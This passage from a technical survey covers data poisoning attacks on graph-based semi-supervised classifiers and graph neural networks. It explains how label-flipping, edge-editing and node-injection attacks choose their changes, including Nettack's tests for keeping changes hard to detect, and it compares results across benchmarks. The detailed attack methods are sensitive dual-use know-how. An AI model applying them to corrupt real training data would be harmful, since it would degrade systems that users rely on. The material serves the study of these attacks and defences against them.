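*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* proposes a simpler attack that needs no search. It uses only direct similarities and ignores influence that passes through other unlabelled samples. A labelled sample is a "major influencer" of an unlabelled one if it accounts for more than half of the direct influence that all labelled samples have on it. A labelled sample's major influence range (MIR) is the number of unlabelled samples for which it is the major influencer. The attacker flips the labels of the samples with the highest MIR.

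The score doesn't depend on what the labels are, so the attacker needs neither the true test labels nor an estimate of them. Its rank correlation with the error caused by single flips was about 0.95 on MNIST, but only about 0.42 on CIFAR-10 images of cats and ships. The score shares a weakness with the greedy solver. In the example of the 100 papers, A, B and C each have a third of the influence, so all three score zero and the attacker flips D and E instead.

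The paper compares the attack with Liu and colleagues' two solvers. Choosing 20 labels on MNIST took 7.7 seconds with MIR, 29.7 with the probabilistic solver and 86.5 with the greedy one. Across three datasets, MIR was two to four times faster than the probabilistic solver and 11 to 74 times faster than the greedy one. These speedups are smaller than the "multiple orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. The next table shows the error rate of label propagation when 5% of the samples had labels.

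| Dataset (known labels) | Share flipped | No attack | MIR | Probabilistic | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (650) | 5% | 1.25% | 16.22% | 5.41% | 3.04% |
| MNIST (650) | 20% | 1.25% | 43.98% | 19.46% | 3.04% |
| CIFAR-10 (500) | 20% | 19.12% | 66.29% | 31.90% | 28.90% |
| rcv1 (1,012) | 20% | 11.66% | 42.37% | 39.85% | 38.77% |

MIR did the most damage in every row, although its lead on rcv1 was small. The greedy solver's error on MNIST did not change between about 33 and 130 flips, which suggests that no remaining single flip would have helped the attack.

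These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues needed to flip only five of 1,000 labels to reduce MNIST accuracy to chance, but in the later study their greedy solver flipped about 33 of 650 labels and reached an error of only 3%. The two studies probably used different graphs, since Liu and colleagues chose γ for each dataset by validation and the later study used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn. The number of flips needed evidently depends a great deal on how the victim builds its graph, so neither result applies to label propagation in general.

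When MIR flipped 20% of 650 MNIST labels, a random forest trained on the inferred labels misclassified 41% of unseen images. However, the strongest attack on label propagation was not always the strongest on the final model. On rcv1, with 5% of samples labelled and 20% of those labels flipped, the random forest's error was 52% with the probabilistic solver and 36% with MIR.

A defender can use the same score to decide which labels to check. In a test on MNIST with 650 labels, MIR flipped 10% of them, and the error was 27%. Rechecking a third as many labels as the attacker had flipped, starting with the highest scores, reduced the error to 16%, while using the same effort to label new samples reduced it only to 24%. The test favours the defender, who checks labels in the same order in which the attacker flipped them.

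### Attacks on graph neural networks

In a GCN, the labels affect the predictions only through the learned weights, so the attacker faces the full bilevel problem. Trying every flip is possible only on very small graphs. Lingam and colleagues did this on a piece of Cora-ML with 93 nodes and three classes, using 19 nodes for training, 19 for validation and 55 for testing. Over ten random splits, the most damaging single flip cut the GCN's average accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%, or about nine more errors per split. On larger graphs, a search can find damaging flips but can't rule out worse ones. The certificates described later are meant to do that.

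An attack from 2020 called LafAK makes the problem manageable by turning the GCN into a linear model. As Lingam and colleagues explain, it first removes the ReLU step, so that the network multiplies the twice-blended features X̂ = Â²X by a single weight matrix. It then replaces the training loss with squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. The best weights now have a closed form, and so do the predictions:

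y_u = X̂_u (X̂_lᵀ X̂_l + λI)⁻¹ X̂_lᵀ y_l

The product in front of y_l takes the place of K. LafAK searches for good flips by gradient descent, using smooth approximations similar to those in the probabilistic solver. It handles only two classes, so on a graph with more, it flips labels between the two most common.

In *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (2022), Liu, Huang and Yi computed an attack without using the neural network. They relied on earlier work showing that some GNNs are equivalent to label propagation followed by training on the inferred labels. Their maximum gradient attack computes how strongly each known label affects the label propagation loss, picks the labels with the largest gradients, and changes them all to the class with the highest number. The attacker can use a similarity graph built from the features in place of the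 real edges. They reported that the attack was about as effective as LafAK and also worked on other GNN architectures.

### Problems with the earlier tests

Lingam and colleagues argue that the experiments behind these attacks did not give the defender a realistic chance. They identify six problems:

- The validation set was much larger than the training set, for example 500 nodes against 140 on Cora-ML. A real defender would train on most of those labels.
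- The studies reported no variation across random splits, although GNN accuracy depends heavily on the split.
- They tested only models without defences.
- They used the same number of labels for every class. A random sample contains more labels from the common classes, which makes flips between those classes less effective.
- They kept the default training settings, which suit clean labels, where a defender would tune the settings to the data.
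- They left the validation labels clean. A defender with clean labels could simply train on those, and Lingam and colleagues reached 85.30% accuracy on Cora-ML in this way with 20 labels per class.

Correcting the last problem makes attacks stronger, since the attacker can now corrupt the validation labels too. Random splits and tuning make attacks weaker, and on Cora-ML this weakening outweighed the gain. With 5% of the labels flipped, LafAK reduced accuracy to 66.43% in the old setup but only to 76.38% in the corrected one. The maximum gradient attack weakened more, and after the defender had tried just 20 combinations of settings, the attack was no better than random flipping at budgets of 5% and 15%.

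### Linear attacks and two-class flips

Lingam and colleagues also designed new attacks. The most successful, SGC-BIN, uses nearly the same linear model as LafAK, but it minimises the total score that the model gives to the correct classes, whereas earlier attacks tried to approximate the number of errors. This total is linear in the labels, so a standard linear programming solver can find the best flips exactly. If the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class each label would change to, each flip changes the total by a fixed amount regardless of the other flips, and the attacker can simply pick the most harmful ones.

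The example of the 100 papers shows why this can help. Flipping A lowers the 100 papers' values by 2/3 each, or about 67 in total, while flipping D lowers a single value by 2. An attacker who minimises the total therefore flips two of A, B and C and causes 100 errors. But the linear objective has its own weakness, because with a budget of one, the same attacker would flip A and cause no errors.

The next table gives accuracy on Cora-ML after each attack in the corrected setup. The label propagation column gives results for the 2019 probabilistic solver, adapted to the graph. With a 5% budget, the attacker flips about seven of the 140 training labels.

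| Share of labels flipped | Label propagation attack | LafAK | SGC-BIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.48% | 76.38% | 76.57% |
| 10% | 76.40% | 73.98% | 69.50% |
| 20% | 63.06% | 63.49% | 55.55% |
| 30% | 57.57% | 52.80% | 47.47% |

SGC-BIN has no advantage at the smallest budget, which Lingam and colleagues consider the most relevant in practice, but it is clearly stronger at budgets of 10% and above. On average, it also beat their "meta" attack, which differentiates through 15 steps of the victim's actual training. In the old setup, the meta attack was stronger at a 5% budget, reducing accuracy to 61.80% compared with 66.80% for SGC-BIN, but its flips transferred less well to tuned models.

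SGC-BIN flips labels only between two classes. In the corrected setup, this restriction usually made the attack stronger, even though an attacker who can use every class has more options. Part of the reason is that the unrestricted attack fits the linear model too closely. When it flipped 15% of labels, accuracy was 6 points higher if the victim trained with the usual classification loss rather than the squared error that the attacker had assumed. For two-class flips, the difference was 0.7 points.

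Lingam and colleagues prove, for an idealised classifier, that concentrating the flips also helps an attacker who chooses labels at random. Suppose a graph has seven classes and the attacker flips 30 of the 100 labels in one of them. If all 30 go to the same wrong class, the correct class leads it by 70 to 30. If they are spread evenly over the other six classes, the correct class leads each by 70 to 5, and a classifier can recover much more easily.

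The attacks on GNNs did not need the true test labels either. SGC-BIN was almost as effective when the attacker used predicted test labels, which is a stricter test than MNIST because GCNs make many more mistakes on citation graphs. Losing access to the edges weakened the attack more. When the attacker had to build a graph from the features alone, flipping 10% of the labels on Cora-ML reduced accuracy to 74.83%, compared with 69.50% when the attacker knew the real graph. Liu, Huang and Yi were therefore right that an attack is possible without the real edges.

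Label flips make neighbouring nodes disagree, but the effect can be small. Lingam and colleagues found that when SGC-BIN flipped 5% of the labels on Cora-ML, the share of edges connecting nodes of the same class fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Since the defender doesn't know the original share, such a small change would be hard to recognise as an attack.

### Tests in 2026

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) tests a defence called CoLAT against LafAK and two of Lingam and colleagues' attacks, NTK and SMulti. NTK is a two-class attack that replaces the linear model with an approximation of a very wide GCN, while SMulti can use all the classes. The paper's results for an undefended GCN are an independent check on the attacks.

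| Graph | No attack | NTK, 10% | NTK, 30% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.70% | 64.70% | 46.26% | 66.73% | 35.61% |
| CiteSeer | 74.10% | 67.22% | 33.19% | 67.42% | 41.00% |
| PubMed | 79.40% | 69.35% | 35.20% | 74.29% | 49.89% |

The attacks still work, but the advantage of two-class flips is less consistent than in the 2024 results. NTK did more damage on CiteSeer and PubMed, while SMulti did more on Cora-ML at the 30% budget.

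Both groups also attacked OGBN-ArXiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers. More than half of its nodes have training labels in the standard split, so it offers a test of whether flipping works only when labels are scarce. In Lingam and colleagues' experiments, SGC-BIN reduced accuracy to 48.20% by flipping 5% of the labels, while random flips left it at 66.90%. Plentiful labels therefore did not protect the model, although 5% of the labels on this graph is more than 4,500 flips. In Bissessur and colleagues' experiments, NTK reduced accuracy only from 70.86% to 70.01% at the same budget. NTK does not scale to a graph of this size, so they had to split the graph and attack each piece separately, which may have weakened the attack.

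## Adding and removing edges in a graph

An attacker who changes edges can leave every label correct. In the archive, authors decide which papers to cite, so they control edges that the librarians never review. Two attacks from the Technical University of Munich shaped much of the later work on this kind of poisoning. Nettack, from 2018, attacks a single target, mainly by changing the target's neighbourhood. Metattack, from 2019, attacks the whole test set, mainly by changing the weights that the model learns.

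### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack uses a linear surrogate in place of the victim's GCN:

Z = softmax( Â² X W )

This is the GCN without its ReLU step, as in LafAK. The attacker trains W once on the clean graph and then keeps it fixed. The product XW gives each paper a score for every topic based on its own words, and Â² blends these scores along the citations. For a target v₀ with original class c₀, the attacker tries to maximise

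max over c ≠ c₀ of [Â²XW]_v₀,c − [Â²XW]_v₀,c₀

This margin is Nettack's measure of success, described earlier, computed on the surrogate. The surrogate misclassifies the target when the margin is positive. The softmax can be omitted because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

The search is greedy. At each step, the algorithm computes the margin that would result from each allowed change, which adds or removes one edge or one word. It keeps the best change and repeats until the budget runs out.

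Suppose a target t has one citation, to a paper a on the same topic. The words in t favour the correct topic by one point, as do the words in a. Two other papers, b₁ and b₂, have no citations, and their words favour a different topic by one point. The margin starts at −1.

1. Linking t to b₁ raises the margin to −0.44, while deleting the link to a leaves it at −1. The algorithm adds b₁.
2. Linking t to b₂ as well would give −0.17, but deleting the link to a gives 0. The algorithm deletes a.
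3. Linking t to b₂ now gives +0.24, and the surrogate misclassifies t.

Zügner and colleagues found that about three changes were enough to fool the surrogate on the Cora-ML graph when the attacker could edit both edges and words. Changing edges had more effect than changing words.

Recomputing Â² for every candidate edge would be slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry in constant time. Word changes are simpler because the margin is linear in X once the rival class is fixed. Changing word i in paper u changes the margin by [Â²]_v₀,u · (W_i,c − W_i,c₀), with the sign depending on whether the attacker adds or removes the word. These calculations are exact for the surrogate. Gradients are a common shortcut, but in their tests gradients often gave poor estimates of the effect of changing an edge and sometimes had the wrong sign.

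### Keeping the changes plausible

Nettack accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The degree test assumes that node degrees follow a power law, in which the number of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for both together. The change passes if the separate estimates fit the degrees only slightly better than the joint one, meaning that twice the difference in log-likelihood is below about 0.004.

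Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed this limit 95% of the time, which is why Zügner and colleagues describe the test as very conservative. But the altered graph shares nearly all its edges with the original, so its degrees should be much closer to the original's than those of an independent sample would be. The test also requires the clean graph, which a defender may not have.

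The other test applies to added words and uses a network in which two words are connected if they occur together in at least one paper. The attacker may add a word to a paper if a random walk from one of the paper's existing words is likely enough to reach the new word in one step. The threshold is half the highest probability any word could have. Without this test, the changes to papers on neural networks included the word "david", which had never occurred in that class. With it, they included words such as "bayesian" and "probability", which had occurred there 28 and 38 times. The attacker can remove words freely, because removal creates no new combinations.

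### What happened after retraining

Nettack computes its changes against fixed weights, so they may not work after the victim trains on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues tested this on five random splits of each graph, with 40 targets per split. The targets were test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margins, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 random ones. The budget for each target was its degree plus two.

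The victims were three trained models: a GCN, a column network (CLN), which is a different kind of GNN, and DeepWalk. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks, without using features or labels, and then passes the vectors to a logistic regression. The table shows the share of targets that each victim classified correctly. In the influencer attack, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target. The random attack linked the target to random nodes of other classes.

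| Graph | Victim | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient attack | Random edges | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 84% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| CiteSeer | CLN | 76% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 54% |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 5% | 38% | 48% |
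| PolBlogs | GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 92% | 47% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63% | 6% | 37% | 30% | 91% |

The direct attack worked on nearly every target when the victim model was a GCN or DeepWalk, so attacks computed on the linear surrogate can transfer to models that resemble it only loosely. The influencer attack was much weaker. On the two citation graphs, it did less damage than adding random edges directly to the target.

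The last row looks wrong, because DeepWalk classified more targets correctly after the influencer attack than before any attack. In the 2019 Metattack experiments, DeepWalk misclassified about 5% of the nodes on the clean PolBlogs graph. The 63% may therefore be an error, although the two studies tested different sets of nodes.

The attacker had a generous budget of the target's degree plus two changes, enough to delete all of the target's original links and add two new ones. Among targets with more than 100 links, the share classified correctly fell from 100% to 5%, compared with a fall from 87.8% to 0.3% for targets with at most five links. But the attacker could make over 100 changes for the well-connected targets, so these results don't show whether a handful would have been enough.

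Knowing the whole graph helped the attacker but was not essential. A direct attack did substantial damage even when the attacker saw only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to the target. An influencer attack needed to see about 75% of the graph and make more changes.

### How Metattack accounts for training

An attacker who wants to damage the whole test set has only a few changes per node. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann designed for this purpose, estimates how each possible edge change would affect the outcome of training. Its surrogate has the same linear form as Nettack's. Training updates the surrogate's weights θ in T steps:

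θ_t+1 = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)

Here α is the step size. Every step uses the adjacency matrix A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A through the entire training run. The attacker differentiates the loss L after training and includes this dependence:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The term ∂L/∂A is the effect on L of changing an edge while the weights are held fixed, and the product after it is the effect that comes through the weights. The sum is called a meta-gradient, a term from research on using gradients to tune a learning algorithm's settings. Metattack in effect treats the graph as one of those settings.

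A toy model shows why an edge's effect through the weights matters. The model has one weight θ, predicts θx for a node with blended feature x, and has the loss ½(θx − 1)². Training starts at θ = 0 and takes one step of size ½. The only labelled node has x = 1 − a, where a is 1 if a certain edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The test node is far from that edge and has x = 1. After training, θ = (1 − a)/2, so the prediction for the test node is 1/2 without the edge and 0 with it.

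A gradient that treats θ as fixed is zero here, because the edge doesn't change the test node's features. The meta-gradient at a = 0 is 1/4, and its positive sign correctly indicates that adding the edge raises the test loss. The value only approximates the increase, because adding an edge changes a by a full unit. The test loss rises by 3/8, from 1/8 to 1/2.

The full attack works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes.
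2. Train a new surrogate from random weights for 100 steps and compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Score each pair. If the pair has no edge, the score is the meta-gradient. If it has an edge, the score is the negative of the meta-gradient, because the attacker would be deleting the edge.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided that the change passes the degree test and leaves no node without edges.
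5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges means about 400 rounds, each with its own training run.

### Training loss or pseudo-labels

Without the true test labels, the attacker can maximise the loss on the labelled nodes instead. Zügner and Günnemann argue that a model with a high training loss will probably also do badly on the test nodes. But a model can also fit its labelled nodes perfectly and still misclassify the rest, so an attacker who maximises the training loss will miss changes that cause overfitting.

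Pseudo-labels avoid this problem by letting the attacker estimate the loss on the test nodes. In these experiments, 90% of the nodes were unlabelled, so this loss covered most of the graph.

The next table shows error rates after each attack changed 5% of the edges. DICE is a simple baseline that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. It uses all the true labels, including those of the test nodes. The "fixed weights" column is for an attack that ignores the effect of edges on training, and the last three columns are for Metattack with different objectives.

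| Graph | Victim | No attack | DICE | Fixed weights | Training loss | Pseudo-labels | True test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 22.0% | 24.5% | 21.0% |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 17.3% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 30.3% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| CiteSeer | CLN | 28.3% | 29.1% | 28.4% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
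| PolBlogs | GCN | 6.4% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 16.3% | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 7.6% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 18.7% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

Pseudo-labels gave a stronger attack on the GCN than training loss did on all three graphs, and knowing the true test labels made little difference overall. The advantage of pseudo-labels depended on the budget, however. When the attacker changed 10% of the edges, the two objectives were about equally effective on average, and training loss gave the GCN a higher error on Cora-ML (37.3%, compared with 34.5% for pseudo-labels). At a 1% budget, neither objective raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML by more than half a percentage point.

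The increase from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML amounts to about 200 more errors among roughly 2,500 unlabelled nodes, or one for every two edges changed. On CiteSeer, the attack lowered the accuracy of the GCN to 65.4% and that of the CLN to 67.8%. A logistic regression that ignored the graph and used only the words of each paper was more accurate than both.

The attack transferred inconsistently to DeepWalk. DeepWalk's error rose from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs, which has only two classes, but didn't rise on CiteSeer. An attacker with less information did less damage. When the attacker could see only 30% of Cora-ML's nodes, Metattack with a 10% budget raised the GCN's error to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker could see the whole graph.

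The attack doesn't seem to need to simulate training accurately. When the surrogate trained for 10 steps instead of 100, a 5% budget raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 29.7%, higher than the 24.5% in the table. On CiteSeer and PolBlogs, the shorter simulation weakened the attack on the GCN.

### Swapping the weights

Metattack changes the graph, so a model trained on it learns different weights. To find out whether the changed graph or the different weights cause the errors, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed. They then tested each set of weights on each graph. The table shows the accuracy.

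| | Clean graph | Poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the clean graph | 85% | 83% |
| Weights from the poisoned graph | 52% | 49% |

With clean weights, changing about 2,000 edges raised the error by only two percentage points, whereas poisoned weights raised it by 33 points even on the clean graph. Nearly all the harm therefore came through training. This is consistent with the results of the fixed-weights attack, which does not account for training and barely raised the error on the citation graphs.

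A defender who recovers a clean copy of the graph would therefore still have to retrain on it or go back to weights from before the attack. The old weights would have kept 83% accuracy here without anyone having to find the altered edges.

The test covers only one graph, an unusually large budget, and an attack built to disrupt training. Nettack's changes also worked when the victim's weights stayed fixed, which is expected given how Nettack chooses its changes. Edges near a target can change its prediction directly, but edges can corrupt the weights only by affecting the outputs for labelled nodes, because the training loss depends only on those outputs.

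### What the altered edges have in common

Zügner and Günnemann also examined which edges Metattack had changed on Cora-ML:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About 81% of the changes were additions, and most of those connected nodes of different classes. Together with the deletions within classes, 87% of the changes reduced homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. This makes sense when the attacked model averages over neighbours, and many later defences tried to use this pattern to filter out suspicious edges.

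Every change that DICE makes reduces homophily, but it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for Metattack. Lower homophily therefore doesn't explain Metattack's strength, and the choice of node pairs must matter a great deal. Part of the gap could also come from the mix of changes, because DICE chooses at random between adding and deleting edges, while Metattack mostly adds them. A baseline that only added random edges between classes would have been a closer comparison.

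Zügner and Günnemann also looked at how far apart the two nodes of each added edge had been, how many shortest paths ran through the new edge, and the degrees of the nodes. They found only a slight tendency for added edges to connect distant, low-degree nodes, and left open what makes these edges so harmful.

### Larger graphs

Metattack computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes, about the size of PubMed. OGBN-ArXiv has 169,343 nodes, so its adjacency matrix has about 29 billion entries. Storing a four-byte gradient for each would take about 115 gigabytes. For PubMed, Zügner and Günnemann used a less demanding approximation that adds up ordinary gradients during training. With a 5% budget, this attack raised the GCN's error from 13.8%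 to 16.4%, only slightly above the 15.3% that DICE achieved.

Later attacks avoid working with the full matrix. SGA extracts a small subgraph around the target and searches only there. PR-BCD optimises over one random block of possible edges at a time. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom et al., 2026) tested both on OGBN-ArXiv with budgets of one to five edges per target, alongside a naive attack called L¹D-RND, which picks edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate. The other attacks in the benchmark didn't finish within the 120-hour limit.

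The next table shows the share of initially correct targets that the victim misclassified after retraining. GraphSAGE is a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features.

| Attack | GCN, 1 edge | GCN, 5 edges | GraphSAGE, 1 edge | GraphSAGE, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.0% | 74.7% |
| PR-BCD | 22.0% | 39.3% | 17.3% | 26.0% |
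| L¹D-RND | 17.3% | 38.7% | 17.3% | 34.7% |

SGA shows that targeted edge attacks can work on a graph of this size. PR-BCD was barely better than the naive attack on the GCN and worse on GraphSAGE with five edges. However, its surrogate was a GCN, which put it at a disadvantage against GraphSAGE.

Against the GCN, SGA achieved a misclassification rate of 36.7% with one edge and 58.7% with five, whether or not the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. This is plausible because five edges out of more than a million can hardly affect the learned weights. On large graphs, a targeted attack with a small budget seems to work almost entirely through the target's neighbourhood, the opposite of what the weight-swapping test showed.

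### Attacks under common conditions

Comparing attacks is difficult when each study uses its own targets, data splits and training settings. Ngo and colleagues therefore tested six published attacks and L¹D-RND in one framework, with more than 453,000 training runs on six graphs. They tuned the settings of the victim and surrogate models on clean validation data, used five random splits with three runs each, and allowed the attacker one to five changes per target. The benchmark covers only targeted attacks, so it doesn't include Metattack.

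Ngo and colleagues also chose targets differently from most earlier studies, which had copied Nettack's method of selecting 40 nodes without regard to degree. They used 50 correctly classified nodes: 10 each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the widest margin and the narrowest margin, plus 10 random ones.

The table shows misclassification rates for a GCN trained after a single edge change. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous graphs, in which connected nodes often belong to different classes.

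| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| GOttack | 33.3% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 27.1% | 13.6% |
| PR-BCD | 32.8% | 34.3% | 29.6% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| PGD | 31.7% | 30.8% | 33.6% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| FGA | 30.0% | 31.9% | 35.3% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| SGA | 29.3% | 25.2% | 34.1% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| L¹D-RND | 15.5% | 16.3% | 9.7% | 35.6% | 34.7% |

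Despite its age, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks on the citation graphs, across all budgets and four undefended models. On the heterophilous graphs, it was nearly the worst, and the naive attack did much better. This weakness would not have appeared in an evaluation on citation graphs alone.

In the benchmark, attacks on the highest-degree targets succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even though the victims had no defences, because a few changed edges are a small part of a large neighbourhood. The high success rates in earlier studies, including Nettack with its generous budget, therefore apply mainly to nodes with few links or to attackers whose budget grows with the target's degree.

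Tuning the victim model also had a large effect, but not always in the same direction. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable than models with fixed settings on Cora and CiteSeer, and sometimes more robust on PubMed. Lingam and colleagues had found that tuning weakened label-flipping attacks on Cora-ML, but that result doesn't carry over to attacks on edges.

Ngo and colleagues measured each attack with fixed weights and again after retraining. On the three citation graphs, a single change by Nettack caused the models to misclassify 27.8% of targets with fixed weights and 32.5% after retraining, averaged over the four models. Most of the damage was therefore present before the weights changed. Retraining can also flip the predictions for a few narrow-margin targets by chance, so poisoned weights may account for less than the 4.7-point difference.

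### Graphs with language-model features

The experiments described so far used simple features, such as which words occur in a paper. Many newer systems use a language model to turn each node's text into a feature vector for the GNN. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) combined eight such text encoders with three GNNs and compared the resulting 24 victim models with the same GNNs using traditional text features.

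The attacker knew the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but not the victim's model. Ma and colleagues tested three targeted edge attacks, three attacks on overall accuracy, and three attacks on the text. They used Cora, PubMed, part of an Amazon product graph, and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

The table shows the accuracy of a GCN before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. For each graph, it compares traditional features with the encoder that did best under attack, which was E5-Large, a text encoder from Microsoft, on Cora and TAPE on the other graphs. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes explanations, and a smaller model encodes them along with the original text. The accuracies before the attack are calculated from the reported accuracy after the attack and the relative drop.

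| Graph | Traditional, before | Traditional, after | Best encoder, before | Best encoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| PubMed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Amazon products | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7% | 51.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

The language-model features had an advantage after the attack on every graph, but much of that advantage existed before it. On the Amazon graph, the advantage was 20 points before the attack and 20.5 after it, so that result provides little evidence about robustness. On the other three graphs, the advantage grew by about three or four points.

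The Nettack experiment on Cora provides a cleaner comparison. The targets had more than ten links each, and the attacker made up to five changes per target. A GCN with traditional features and one with KEA, another encoder that uses GPT-3.5, both classified about 85% of the targets correctly on the clean graph. After the attack, the GCN with traditional features classified 58% correctly and the one with KEA classified 68% correctly, so the better features reduced the damage here.

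Language-model features didn't always help. On PubMed, Metattack caused a relative drop in GCN accuracy of 16.9% with LLaMA features and 14.0% with traditional features. The GNN mattered too. When Metattack changed 20% of PubMed's edges, TAPE features gave 84.9% accuracy with a GCN and 94.1% with GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE was also the most robust undefended model on the citation graphs in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. Ma and colleagues suggest that keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours' limits the influence of false edges.

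Metattack was weaker in this study than in 2019. The GCN with traditional features lost only 6.4 points on Cora when Metattack changed 20% of the edges, compared with 7.9 points on Cora-ML when it changed 5% in the original experiment. Ma and colleagues used a different graph and tuned their models' settings, which may explain the smaller loss, but they did not test these causes separately.

A language model might also do well because it has already seen the benchmark papers and their topics. To test this, Ma and colleagues trained E5-Large on Tape-arxiv23 with different amounts of test data mixed into its training data. More leaked test data raised accuracy under attack but left the relative drop in accuracy about the same. The advantage over traditional features remained even without leakage. The experiment only simulates leakage during fine-tuning, and a model that saw the papers during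 pretraining might behave differently.

Attacks on the text were weaker than attacks on edges. The most damaging text attack, MAYA, rewrites sentences in the training texts while trying to keep their meaning. With traditional features, it reduced accuracy by at most 7.9% in relative terms, compared with 15.5% for Metattack. On PubMed, Metattack alone left a GCN with features from E5-Large, one of the strongest encoders, at 84.7% accuracy, and adding MAYA reduced it to 77.1%. With traditional features, adding MAYA lowered accuracy by less than one point.

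## Inserting fake nodes and unlabelled samples

An attacker can usually add a record using only what a system offers everyone, such as an account, a manuscript submission or an image upload, whereas flipping a label or deleting a citation requires access to records that someone else controls. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents an attack called NIPA, criticises earlier edge attacks because they change the links of existing accounts, which the attacker does not control. Carlini cites an image classifier trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. Anyone who uploads pictures to a site like that can control some of the training data.

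How easily a fake record gains links depends on the graph. A fake paper can cite any existing paper without permission, and since the benchmark graphs treat citations as two-way links, the cited paper gets a new neighbour. On a social network, the target usually has to accept a friend request. *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some targets will, because people who want social influence tend to accept.

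### What the attacker may add

Inserting nodes enlarges the graph's two matrices and leaves the original entries unchanged:

A′ = [ A, Pᵀ ; P, Q ] and X′ = [ X ; X_f ]

The semicolons separate rows of blocks. P holds the links between fake and existing nodes, Q holds the links among fake nodes, and X_f holds the fake nodes' features. In *GANI* (2022), an attack on overall accuracy, Q is zero, so fake nodes link only to existing ones.

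*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, by Chen and colleagues, limits the attacker in three ways. The attacker can add at most Δ fake nodes, each fake node must have between 1 and b links, and its feature values must fall within the range of values in the original graph. For example, ten fake nodes with up to 20 links each could add up to 200 edges.

Chen and colleagues prove that the best injection attack on a fixed linear GNN does at least as much damage as the best edge attack, with the same budget or less. Where an edge attacker would link node u to node v, an injection attacker can link a fake node to both, give it features that have the same effect on the prediction for u, and then adjust those features to do more harm. However, the comparison favours injection, because a fake node with two links and freely chosen features uses only as much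 of the budget as a single edge.

### Which attacks retrain the victim

Many injection attacks are evasion attacks, in which the fake nodes appear only after training. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) attacks a fixed model by adding just one node. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) also attacks a fixed model. Its attack, G²A²C, needs no surrogate model and uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker improves its choices through trial and reward.

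| Attack | Main feature | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Chooses the fake nodes' links and labels | Trains on the fake nodes |
| *GANI* | Lowers overall accuracy | Trains on the fake nodes |
| *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* | Targets one class | Trains on the fake nodes |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Learns a reusable attack policy | Trains on the fake nodes |
| He and colleagues | Fake users send extreme feature values | Trains on the fake nodes |
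| Tao and colleagues | Adds a single node | Fixed |
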